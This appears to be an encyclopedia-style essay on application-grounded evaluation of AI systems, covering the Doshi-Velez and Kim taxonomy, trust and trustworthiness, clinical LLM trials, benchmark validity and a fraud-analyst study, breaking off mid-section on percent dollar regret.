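# Application-grounded evaluation of AI systems and what it shows about trustworthiness

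## What application-grounded evaluation is

Application-grounded evaluation tests an AI system by having its intended users do its intended task with it and measuring how well they do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the term in research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning models. Researchers have since applied the method to whole systems, including assistants built on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions or write prose on request.

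A diagnostic assistant is a program that reads an account of someone's symptoms and suggests what might be wrong. The easiest way to test it is with exam questions. A fixed set of questions with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and language models do well on medical benchmarks. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that advanced models now match or beat trained physicians on the certification exams for kidney specialists. An exam score is a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for the result one cares about, which here is whether patients get the right diagnosis. It might be a good proxy, but the writer of a multiple-choice question has already picked out the relevant findings and put the right answer among the options, and nobody has done this for a new patient.

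In a more expensive test, volunteers without medical training could work through short, simplified cases with the assistant's help, and researchers could count how often they reach a sensible conclusion. In the most expensive test, doctors could use the assistant while diagnosing their own patients.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came close to this last arrangement with AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google that earlier studies had tested on actors trained to play patients. At a Boston primary care practice, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments typed out their complaints to AMIE up to five days beforehand. Their doctors then received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation by video link and could intervene, but never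 had to. The researchers checked the patients' charts eight weeks later and found that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

That percentage is one possible outcome measure, a quantity used to judge whether the work went better. The study had others, including self-report, which records how useful users think a system is and may not agree with measured results. For example, doctors said they felt better prepared for the visit.

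Would the visits have gone worse without AMIE? Nobody can tell from this study, because every patient talked to AMIE. The missing piece is a comparator, something to measure the assisted work against. Brodeur and colleagues did have one for a narrower question. They asked independent clinicians to rate AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' diagnoses without knowing which were which, and the ratings came out about equal. Yet the doctors had AMIE's list available before they drew up their own, so even this was no comparison with unassisted doctors. (The study set out to show that the arrangement was feasible and safe, and for that purpose a single group is a reasonable design.)

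The usual way to isolate an AI system's effect is a randomised trial, which assigns people or cases to conditions by chance. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that compared AMIE-assisted care with usual care for complex heart patients. A weaker design compares doctors with their own earlier performance. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, again with a model's suggestions. This removes differences between doctors, but the advice always came with a second look at the case, and some doctors would presumably have corrected themselves on a second look anyway.

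### The three types of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and on what task. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do real work. For example, doctors make diagnoses, or pupils use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this type whenever a researcher has a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests the objective the system was built for. It is also the most expensive type, because it takes trained people's time and needs careful design to produce a meaningful result.

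In application-grounded evaluation, experts may do either the exact task or a simpler or partial version of it. The simpler version shortens the experiment and makes more experts willing to join. Allowing it loosens the standard considerably, because it covers both a doctor who reads a two-page case for ten minutes and a doctor who does everything except speak to the patient.

For both set-ups, they name as a baseline how much an explanation written by a human helps another human with the same task. This baseline is demanding because a machine's explanation may well help more than no explanation but less than two sentences from a colleague. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a more recent trial of the kind the taxonomy describes, in which physicians received a language model's advice in one of several formats and a control group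 received none. The format mattered a good deal. Physicians scored 5.0 percentage points above the control group with the model's standard output and 2.5 points above it with a list of alternative diagnoses, though in both cases the margin of error included zero. Because the control group received no advice, the trial can show whether the model's advice helps but not whether a colleague's note would have helped more.

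Human-grounded evaluation also uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. Lay people can often take part, so the pool of participants is larger and the study costs less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it when the target users are hard to recruit, and for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under severe time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

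Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. A researcher picks a formal measure to stand for the quality of interest and scores the system on it. For example, the measure might be the number of factors a model takes into account, on the assumption that people can follow a model more easily when it has few factors. This kind of evaluation costs little and needs no ethics approval, but choosing the measure is difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it the right choice once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, when a method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

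The cheaper types of evaluation can still be good science. The paper's rule is that the evaluation should match the claim, so a researcher who claims only to have found a faster way of fitting simple models doesn't need to test it with doctors, but one who claims to have helped doctors does. The paper also calls for results from the three types to inform one another. It describes a large grid with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. The grid could show which proxies to trust for which tasks. The paper acknowledges that filling it would be expensive, since every cell needs a trial in a real application.

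### From explanations to whole systems

The taxonomy is about explanations because of a concern the paper calls incompleteness. A problem is incomplete when part of what people want is missing from its formal statement. This differs from uncertainty, which can be measured, as when engineers calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. The paper's medical example of incompleteness is a system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. It could score perfectly on its own target and still be a poor guide to prescribing. An explanation of its recommendations gives a doctor the chance to notice what is missing.

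"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" exempts two kinds of system from the need for explanation: those whose errors have no serious consequences, and those studied and validated in real use well enough for people to rely on them. Its examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The second exemption deserves more attention than it gets, because it accepts that evidence from use can justify relying on a system without an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations in real tasks, could easily be extended to test the system itself.

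In research on fraud detection, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes application-grounded evaluation as concerned with the performance of the model and user together. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) sets stricter requirements. The evaluation must use a real task, real data and real users, and it must have a sound way to isolate what the explanation contributes.

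*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) then applied the term to language models in general. Its running example is a model that summarises someone's earlier emails and chats to help them write the next message. A benchmark would compare the model's summary with a reference summary written under generic instructions, and human raters could judge whether it is fluent. Neither would show whether the summary helps with writing the reply, because that depends on who is replying, to whom and when. Liao and Xiao therefore judge a test separately on how closely its setting resembles the real one and how closely its measure reflects what people in that setting need. Application-grounded studies do best on both criteria but cost the most.

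Within that class they separate controlled studies, in which researchers set the task, from field studies, in which people use the system in their ordinary work. Field studies are more realistic and can reveal needs nobody had thought to measure, but they give researchers less control, and findings from one workplace may not hold in another.

The concern is much older than the term. A digest of a study by Julia Galliers and Karen Sparck Jones, printed in *CLARE*, a report on an early language-processing system, distinguishes a language system from the "setup", which is the system together with its surroundings, and says that evaluators had paid too little attention to the surroundings. A related term today is "impact evaluation". *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) uses it for measuring how real-world use of a text-generating system changes an organisation's key performance indicators, and finds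 very little of it in the research literature. The two ideas only partly overlap. A hospital that compares its waiting times before and after it installs an assistant has evaluated impact, though no researcher set anyone a task. A trial with doctors on written cases counts as application-grounded for Doshi-Velez and Kim, but has no real-world impact to measure. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) says that application-grounded work on explanations of language models is rare because it takes time and is specific to one application.

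Application-grounded evaluation matters most for human-facing systems, whose effect depends on a person who reads, questions, accepts or rejects the output. A diagnostic assistant is one example, because a correct suggestion does not help the patient if the doctor dismisses it. A postal sorter is not human-facing, so evaluators can judge it almost entirely by its error rate.

### Trust and trustworthiness

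Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not they have good grounds for it. Trustworthiness is the system's fitness to be relied on for a stated task, by stated users, under stated conditions. People often use the two words interchangeably despite this difference.

The separation follows Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust always has a particular content, which they call a contract. A loan officer may trust a credit-scoring model to predict defaults but not to treat applicants fairly. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) agrees and adds that trustworthiness depends on context. On either account, we can't say whether a model is trustworthy without specifying the job.

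Other definitions require evidence. *Letting Go of the Numbers* defines a system as trustworthy when it comes with evidence that it is dependable in its context of use and its users are aware of what it can do. This is a sensible thing to ask of a vendor, but it is less useful as a definition because it excludes dependable systems that nobody has tested yet, and the purpose of a test is to find out about a property the system already has.

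It is easy to make people trust a system that isn't trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who believes a model's predictions because the program has a polished interface. The belief could turn out to be true, since well-funded developers may produce both good interfaces and good models, but the interface doesn't make the predictions right. The researchers propose testing for such cases by measuring how much people trust the system, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, it wasn't based on the model's quality and was unwarranted. People misuse a system when they trust it more than it deserves, and they leave a good one unused when they trust it too little.

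People can also trust a system too little. A nurse who has had years of false alarms from an old monitor might silence its accurate replacement. Real instances are harder to identify. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through vignettes, which are written cases treated as if they were real. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. These scores are consistent with two explanations. The physicians may have discounted good advice from the model, or they may not have known what to ask it. If they didn't know what to ask, the model was suited to answering the researchers' prompts but much less suited to helping these physicians, and their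 trust in it was about right.

Trust can also rest on knowledge that a trial with users cannot supply. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows David Hays's 1979 definition, in which trust arises from knowing where something comes from as well as what it can do. A trial addresses only what the system can do, so a hospital may learn from one that diagnoses improved and still know nothing about the data that went into the model.

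### Borderline cases

Few real studies fully meet the definition, and the most common departure is to replace professionals with students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of those with the model got it right and nobody in the control group did. Students are the right participants for testing whether the model helps students, but they are probably poor stand-ins for rheumatologists, who would already know much of what the model supplied. Practising physicians in the 2024 trial gained only two points. Differences in the cases and the models must explain some of the gap between that and the students' 45-point gain,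 but expertise very likely explains some of it too.

Trials in which real users work on vignettes are harder to classify. The nephrology trial had 97 participants, three quarters of whom gave nephrology as their specialty, and they worked on complex open-ended cases. It qualifies under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule on partial tasks. Amarasinghe and colleagues have stricter requirements, including data from the setting where people will use the system, which would exclude any invented case. Brodeur and colleagues expected real patients, unlike actors, to bring anxiety, uneven health knowledge, odd phrasing and complaints that fit no script, and a vignette fairly clearly leaves these out. A doctor reading a vignette also never has to draw the crucial fact out of anyone. It seems best to count such trials as application-grounded for the part of the job they include, here reasoning about a case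 that someone else has written up, and to draw no conclusion about the rest.

A study in which experts grade outputs they never use is not application-grounded, however eminent the experts are. Such studies are very common. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes human evaluation of language models largely as scoring outputs on fixed scales or choosing between pairs, and *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) lists direct expert review among the main strategies, alongside benchmarks and using one model to judge another. An expert's grade is evidence about quality, but the grader is like a teacher marking homework, as Jacovi and colleagues observe, and bears no risk if the answer is wrong. The grader also doesn't have to find the useful sentence while a patient waits. Doshi-Velez and Kim classify choosing between two explanations as human-grounded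 evaluation, and expert grading belongs in the same category.

| Who takes part | The real task | A partial or written version | Judging output without using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Application-grounded: doctors given AMIE's summary before a visit | Application-grounded for the part tested: kidney specialists on vignettes | Human-grounded: specialists grading answers |
| Students | Application-grounded if the tool is for students | The same; otherwise human-grounded: the rheumatology trial, read as evidence about specialists | Human-grounded |
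| Lay volunteers | Application-grounded if the tool is for the public | The same; otherwise human-grounded | Human-grounded: choosing the better of two explanations |

A single study can fall into more than one cell. AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, and the researchers stored these plans without showing them to patients or doctors. Clinicians later rated them against the doctors' own plans in a retrospective review, in which experts judge the written record of a case without having seen the patient. They found AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. Although the patients and clinic were real, no one acted on AMIE's plans, so this finding is no different from other expert grading.

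## The argument that trustworthiness has to be tested in use

The case for testing AI systems with the people who will use them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is trustworthy for a stated task, stated users and stated conditions, and never in general.
2. An evaluation should match the claim that someone makes from it.
3. A proxy is evidence only so far as someone has shown that it predicts the result it stands for.
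4. For human-facing systems researchers have seldom shown this, and they have sometimes shown that it is false.
5. Claims that a human-facing system is trustworthy therefore need tests in use, at least to validate the proxies.

A defender of benchmarks could accept the first three premises, which concern the meaning of trustworthiness and the nature of evidence. The fourth is a factual claim that better results for benchmarks could overturn.

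### Trustworthy for a stated job

Jacovi and colleagues reach the relative view of trustworthiness through an example about accuracy. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance. A loan officer can still rely on it for some groups of applicants if an explanation shows that it is usually right about them and usually wrong about others. High overall accuracy can also mislead, since a medical classifier may do well on samples like the ones it learned from and badly on samples with unusual features.

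Language models make this harder to predict because people use them for so many things. *Establishing Trustworthiness* argues that a benchmark result justifies trust when someone uses the model for the same task, but that nobody knows what performance to expect when the task is outside the benchmark, as it often is.

An AI system's behaviour also depends on the software around the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) discuss alignment, which means roughly that a system behaves as its users and overseers intend. They imagine two clinical assistants that run on an identical model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, one assistant returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything.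 They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding (the instructions, memory, tools and interface around the model) and C is the context, including who the users are and who supervises them. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C stay constant or make no difference.

This is correct, but M could still predict B very well without determining it, if models differed a lot and set-ups differed only a little. Models do differ a lot in general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index of capability, and its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this index matches models' scores on the separate benchmarks very well. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even for benchmarks from different categories. A correlation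 of 1 would mean that every benchmark put the models in the same order. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that fills in a model's missing scores from a pattern with only two factors. If strong models are strong at nearly everything, a hospital might reasonably buy the strongest one without assessing its trustworthiness for a stated task.

The hospital can sensibly start with the strongest model, but a ranking doesn't show whether that model is good enough. Epoch AI is also unsure why the scores move together. They may reflect one deep ability, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The post reports slight evidence for separate abilities in a second, weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well at multi-step computer tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. If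 abilities are separate, models could do much worse than the index suggests at a job no developer has trained them for. All of these scores also come from tests that didn't involve a user.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this rule into a labelling requirement, under which anyone who claims that a system is aligned should say where the evidence comes from. It can come from the model's training and weights, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a whole interaction, or the deployed system at work within an organisation's rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that most of the evidence is about responses, although many of the claims are about deployment.

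To support this, they audited 16 benchmarks. Two coders from outside the author team read each benchmark's paper and documentation and gave it 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects of interaction, such as how a model handles an unclear request or keeps track of what the user said earlier. A 2 meant that the benchmark explicitly measured the aspect. The coders agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). None of the 16 benchmarks scored above 0 for helping users check an answer, for example through citations or signs of uncertainty. Only one scored above 0 for letting users steer how the model reaches its answer, and it got a 1. Although the makers of WildBench drew on more than a million logs of real conversations, it marks single responses against a checklist and scored 0 on six of the eight aspects.

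Vishwarupe and colleagues took their eight aspects from research on human–computer interaction, and they accept that a list from another field would have produced a different audit. The audit also shows only what benchmarks leave out. A benchmark that leaves out checking could still happen to rank systems by how much they help users.

A second study varied the scaffolding, running three models under four set-ups. Coders scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced each one. Instructions meant to help users check the output raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on that aspect from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. So a developer can't predict the effect of the scaffolding without knowing the model. No user relied on any of these answers, though, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have used the aids to checking that appeared in the text.

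A strict matching rule would also require a separate evaluation for every deployment, so laboratories could no longer compare their models, which is much of what benchmarks are for. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that every laboratory use standard scaffolds. This would restore comparison, but a hospital with its own instructions and interface would still have to guess how far the standard result applied to it. Shrivastava (2025), in *DICE*, would instead have the people who deploy a model choose many of the measures. For example, a psychiatrist who wants help with preliminary assessments might ask whether the model discourages self-harm and whether it tends to agree with harmful thoughts. Such measures fit the claim much better, but two clinics that chose different ones might not be able to compare their results.

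Companies might object that they already evaluate deployed systems through usage data and experiments on live users. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system serves the company that runs it, and that users may want something else, such as a way to check the system's output. This seems right about clicks, but a company that measured whether its users made better decisions would be doing application-grounded evaluation.

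### When a proxy counts as evidence

Evaluators don't have the resources to match a test to every claim, so most evaluation relies on proxies. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers, because they can't observe a trait like personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, that is, whether its scores support conclusions about what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same theory to machine learning. It treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, so any wider conclusion drawn from a score needs assumptions that connect the two.

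Jacovi and colleagues name three such assumptions. The test data must represent the cases users will bring. Those cases must not change much over time. The scoring must reflect the contract, so that a system can pass only if it can keep it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark makers defend their assumptions. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced new language-model benchmarks. About 53% of these papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. This is a fairly generous count, since it includes authors' suggestions that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The resulting errors can be subtle. For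 example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how well it will handle large numbers.

A buyer's narrower worry is that a benchmark may not cover their own use. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 benchmarks for items relevant to a given use. A search for items on writing programming functions returned mostly Python items, and the models ranked differently on different subsets of the results. A company that works in another language would learn little from the combined score.

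Still, demanding proof that a proxy predicts anything may seem excessive. Most people accept a driving test without asking for a study that links test results to accidents. By the same reasoning, clean and sensible questions on the right subject should be good evidence, and the way to improve a flawed benchmark is to fix its questions.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this idea on four popular multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and on repaired versions of them, which had faulty items removed or the wording changed. They ran 23 models on both versions and on eight other tasks that need similar everyday knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request. Benchmark scores predicted performance best, and most consistently, on only two of the eight tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether stories are physically plausible. On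 average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task shared at most slightly more than one model, and a model's rank differed by six places between the two. The repaired versions predicted task performance no better than the originals, and one did much worse, with a correlation of 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original.

Some of the study's tasks had only a few dozen items, the models were open ones well behind today's best, and 23 models are too few to separate common sense from general ability with any confidence. But the study does show that improving a test's questions does not necessarily improve its predictions. A driving test persuades people because the candidate has to drive, whereas a multiple-choice question about everyday life involves very little of any job that someone would give to a language model.

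### Proxies for systems that people use

Gevers and Daelemans compared tests that involve only models. When a person uses the system, a proxy can also fail because the person may behave differently in the test than on the job.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested the same system with both a proxy task and an actual decision-making task. Online participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI got six of the 24 meals wrong. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals with known fat content or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

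In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this kind of task to test whether people understand a model. In the real task, a separate group of 102 people judged the fat content. Eighteen of them worked without the AI, 19 saw its answer without an explanation, and 65 saw its answer with explanations. The study counts as application-grounded because members of the public are the intended users of a nutrition aid.

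| | Proxy task: predict the AI's decision | Real task: judge the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | Example meals 3.55, ingredient lists 3.40 | Example meals 3.44, ingredient lists 3.68 |
| Preferred by most people | Example meals (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI erred | Example meals 40%, ingredient lists 41% | Example meals 63%, ingredient lists 48% |

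People trusted and preferred a different version in each of the two tasks. In the real task, they said they trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, yet they overruled the AI's mistakes more often when they had the example meals. A developer who asked users which version they preferred would have released the one with which they accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

Oddly, participants in the proxy task preferred the better design. But a developer could hardly have known to follow their preferences, because accuracy on the proxy task was the same for both kinds of explanation.

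Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when they are judging a meal they can skim it and accept the AI's answer. A follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking probably made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. If so, researchers who choose the right task can still get the wrong answer when their way of observing people changes how those people work.

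The stakes in these experiments were very low, and each person saw only three AI errors with each kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so those results are unlikely to be due to chance. One meal-judging task can show that proxies sometimes fail, but not how often.

Later studies found similar gaps with language models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and compared models answering alone with people who could chat to a model before answering. Alone, GPT-4o beat the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves. Across questions, a model's accuracy alone had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people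 using it, compared with around 0.9 if the users had made no difference. Chang and colleagues found two causes with opposite effects. People worded their questions less clearly than the benchmark, which lowered accuracy, but they also sometimes noticed a model's mistakes, which raised it, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to notice.

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) reports a study of 243 programmers in which differences between models' benchmark scores were not proportional to differences in the programmers' productivity. The programmers' preferences correlated with how helpful they thought the model was, but not necessarily with their own performance.

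General ability does carry over to use, however, and this is the best reply that defenders of benchmarks have. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or none. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. In a larger experiment, Merali (2025) found that over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took about 8% less time on a task for each year newer their model was. In ChatBench, the stronger model also stayed ahead when people used it. When two models differ greatly in ability, their order on benchmarks is probably a fair guide to their order in use.

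In the 2025 experiment, the quality of the models' unaided work rose steadily with computing power, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed flat from one model generation to the next. Using any model raised grades by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but using a better model only made people faster. Merali says the experiment may understate what current models can do, because participants had a plain chat interface with few tools. A benchmark would have shown progress over those generations that a client reading the finished reports would not have seen. Quality did improve among the translators, so the pattern seems to depend on the profession, which the models' scores alone could not have shown.

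Nor can a ranking of models tell a hospital whether its clinicians would do better with an assistant than without one.

### How much testing in use is enough

Even if trustworthiness has to be tested in use, not every system needs its own trial. One good trial could show that a cheap test predicts results for a certain kind of task, and developers could then rely on that test until the task, the users or the models change enough to cast doubt on it. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow the field down, and they call for research into why proxies fail, so that others can design cheap ones that work. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), consider it an open question how to simplify a task without losing what matters about it. They suggest starting from what users need. If users need to know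 when to ignore the AI, for example, a test could measure whether they can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

Finale Doshi-Velez co-wrote the paper that introduced application-grounded evaluation, but in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, an undated draft, she and Elena Glassman argue that even studies with real users are insufficient if researchers assign the tasks. They give two reasons. First, people can give a language model an almost unlimited variety of inputs, so no study can cover the likely ones. Second, what counts as a correct output often depends on what the user wants at that moment, whereas an assigned task fixes the purpose, and therefore the standard of correctness, in advance. For example, one clinician may want a summary of a patient's history to spot chronic conditions, while another may want one to see whether a new drug is safe. A summary that serves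 the first purpose could leave out the one fact that matters for the second.

They argue that advance tests can only flag problems. A model that does badly in them will probably do badly in use, but one that does well may still fail. They therefore propose that users check outputs as they work, with help from the software. Spam filters and spell-checkers already work this way when they mark a suspicious message or word and leave the decision to the user. A summarising tool might summarise what it left out, or sort the omitted material into groups for the reader to look through.

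The burden falls mainly on the user, who has to do a lot of checking on every task. People ask for a summary because they don't have time to read the documents, and checking for omissions uses up part of the time they saved. Omissions are also the hardest errors to find, because nothing in the summary points to them. The software that helps users check can also be wrong, as Doshi-Velez and Glassman recognise. A system that misjudged what to put in a summary may also misjudge what to list as omitted. None of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited measures whether a system makes this work easier.

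Their objection limits what an assigned-task trial can prove, especially for open-ended tools. It matters much less for narrow and repetitive uses. Doshi-Velez and Glassman accept that enough testing and redesign could justify confidence in a system that summarises clinical notes for one hospital department. Their proposal also still needs trials, because it depends on users checking the output and catching errors. In the meal experiment, people with ingredient lists in front of them gave the wrong answer about half the time when the AI was wrong. To measure whether a checking tool improves on that, researchers can plant errors in a realistic task and count how many of them users find.

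## Fraud analysts and explanations of a model's score

An evaluation can use real experts and real cases and still mislead, as two studies of professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer show. Jesus and colleagues published the first in 2021, and Amarasinghe and colleagues published a redesigned version in 2022. The studies reached different conclusions, even though they involved the same retailer, the same three analysts and the same methods under test, and four researchers worked on both. The model was a conventional statistical one, so the technology is now old, but comparing the studies still shows which design details can change the result.

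### The analysts' job

The retailer's model scores every order's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. In the follow-up's data, which covered about eight weeks of late 2019, the system automatically approved orders scoring below 500 (82% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3%). Analysts reviewed the orders in between, along with some that other rules had flagged, so they worked mostly on orders where the score was little help in telling whether there was fraud. For each order, they could see the addresses, the items, details of the customer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

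The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. People can't easily tell why it scored one order 560 and another 510, so the researchers tested three methods that explain a score after the model produces it. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. TreeSHAP divides the score among the facts about the order, using a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. TreeInterpreter follows the order down each tree and adds up how much each branching moved the score. With all three methods, the analyst saw the six facts that contributed most, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if away from it.

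These methods often gave different reasons for the same score. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average only 23.5% of their facts, or between one and two of the six. LIME also repeated one fact in about 90% of its explanations. Choosing among such lists by reading them would be hard, so Jesus and colleagues proposed measuring how well analysts worked with each instead.

### The original study

Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts more information in each of three stages. The analysts reviewed 200 orders with only the order data, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 900 with the data, the score and an explanation, 300 for each explanation method. All were real past orders whose outcomes the retailer already knew.

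The middle stage was an advance because it separated the explanation's contribution from the score's. An earlier trial tested a system that warned anaesthesiologists about low blood oxygen during surgery. It compared doctors' performance when they had both a prediction and an explanation with their performance when they had neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether the explanation added anything.

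The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. They took about 60 seconds per order with the data alone, 45 with the score, and between 43 and 50 with explanations. Jesus and colleagues concluded that information from the model made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy.

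The evidence for this was fairly thin. The drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which means that if the score made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. That met the study's 10% threshold but not the more usual 5%. The improvement from the score alone to the score with explanations didn't meet even the 10% threshold. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The researchers had chosen the number of orders to detect differences of about 15 points, and these improvements were between 5 and 9.

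The mix of orders is a bigger problem. Jesus and colleagues drew a sample in which half of the orders were fraudulent, whereas the actual rate was about 15%. The analysts passed roughly three quarters of the orders as honest, which might be sensible at the actual rate but meant that they missed most of the fraud in this sample. They caught 36% of it with the data alone and 25% with the score.

The mix of fraudulent and honest orders can even change which condition comes out best. If only 15% of the orders had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of the frauds and blocked the same share of the honest orders, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would have come out ahead because analysts who had them blocked fewer honest customers, and honest customers place most of the orders.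 Real analysts would probably adjust to a different mix, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the retailer could learn little from the original ranking.

### What the follow-up changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues require a real task, real data, real users and sound inference. These requirements are more demanding than they sound. A real task includes a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants, and sound inference needs the right comparisons, enough cases and an analysis that allows for uncertainty.

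The original study had the right users. But its measure treated a $20 order and a $2,000 order alike, its mix of orders was artificial, and its samples were small. The follow-up used the same three analysts, gave them orders they hadn't seen before, and made these changes:

| | Original study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
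| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and error rates | Percent dollar regret |
| Conditions | Data; score; score with each of three explanations | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | About the explanation, where there was one | About confidence and information, in every condition |
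| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

In their normal work, analysts who are unsure escalate to a senior analyst, who investigates further or contacts the customer. The original study did not offer this option, so it recorded a guess wherever an analyst would have asked for help.

The random and irrelevant explanations are placebos. The random ones listed facts that the researchers had picked by chance, and the irrelevant ones listed things like the seconds on the order's time stamp or the last two digits of the customer's internet address. Any list of reasons might make analysts slow down and look again, so an explanation method deserves credit only if analysts do better with its explanations than with either the score alone or the placebos.

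### Percent dollar regret

Percent dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. If every decision is right, it is zero. Its weights are estimates of what each kind of outcome is worth, as a multiple of the order's value:

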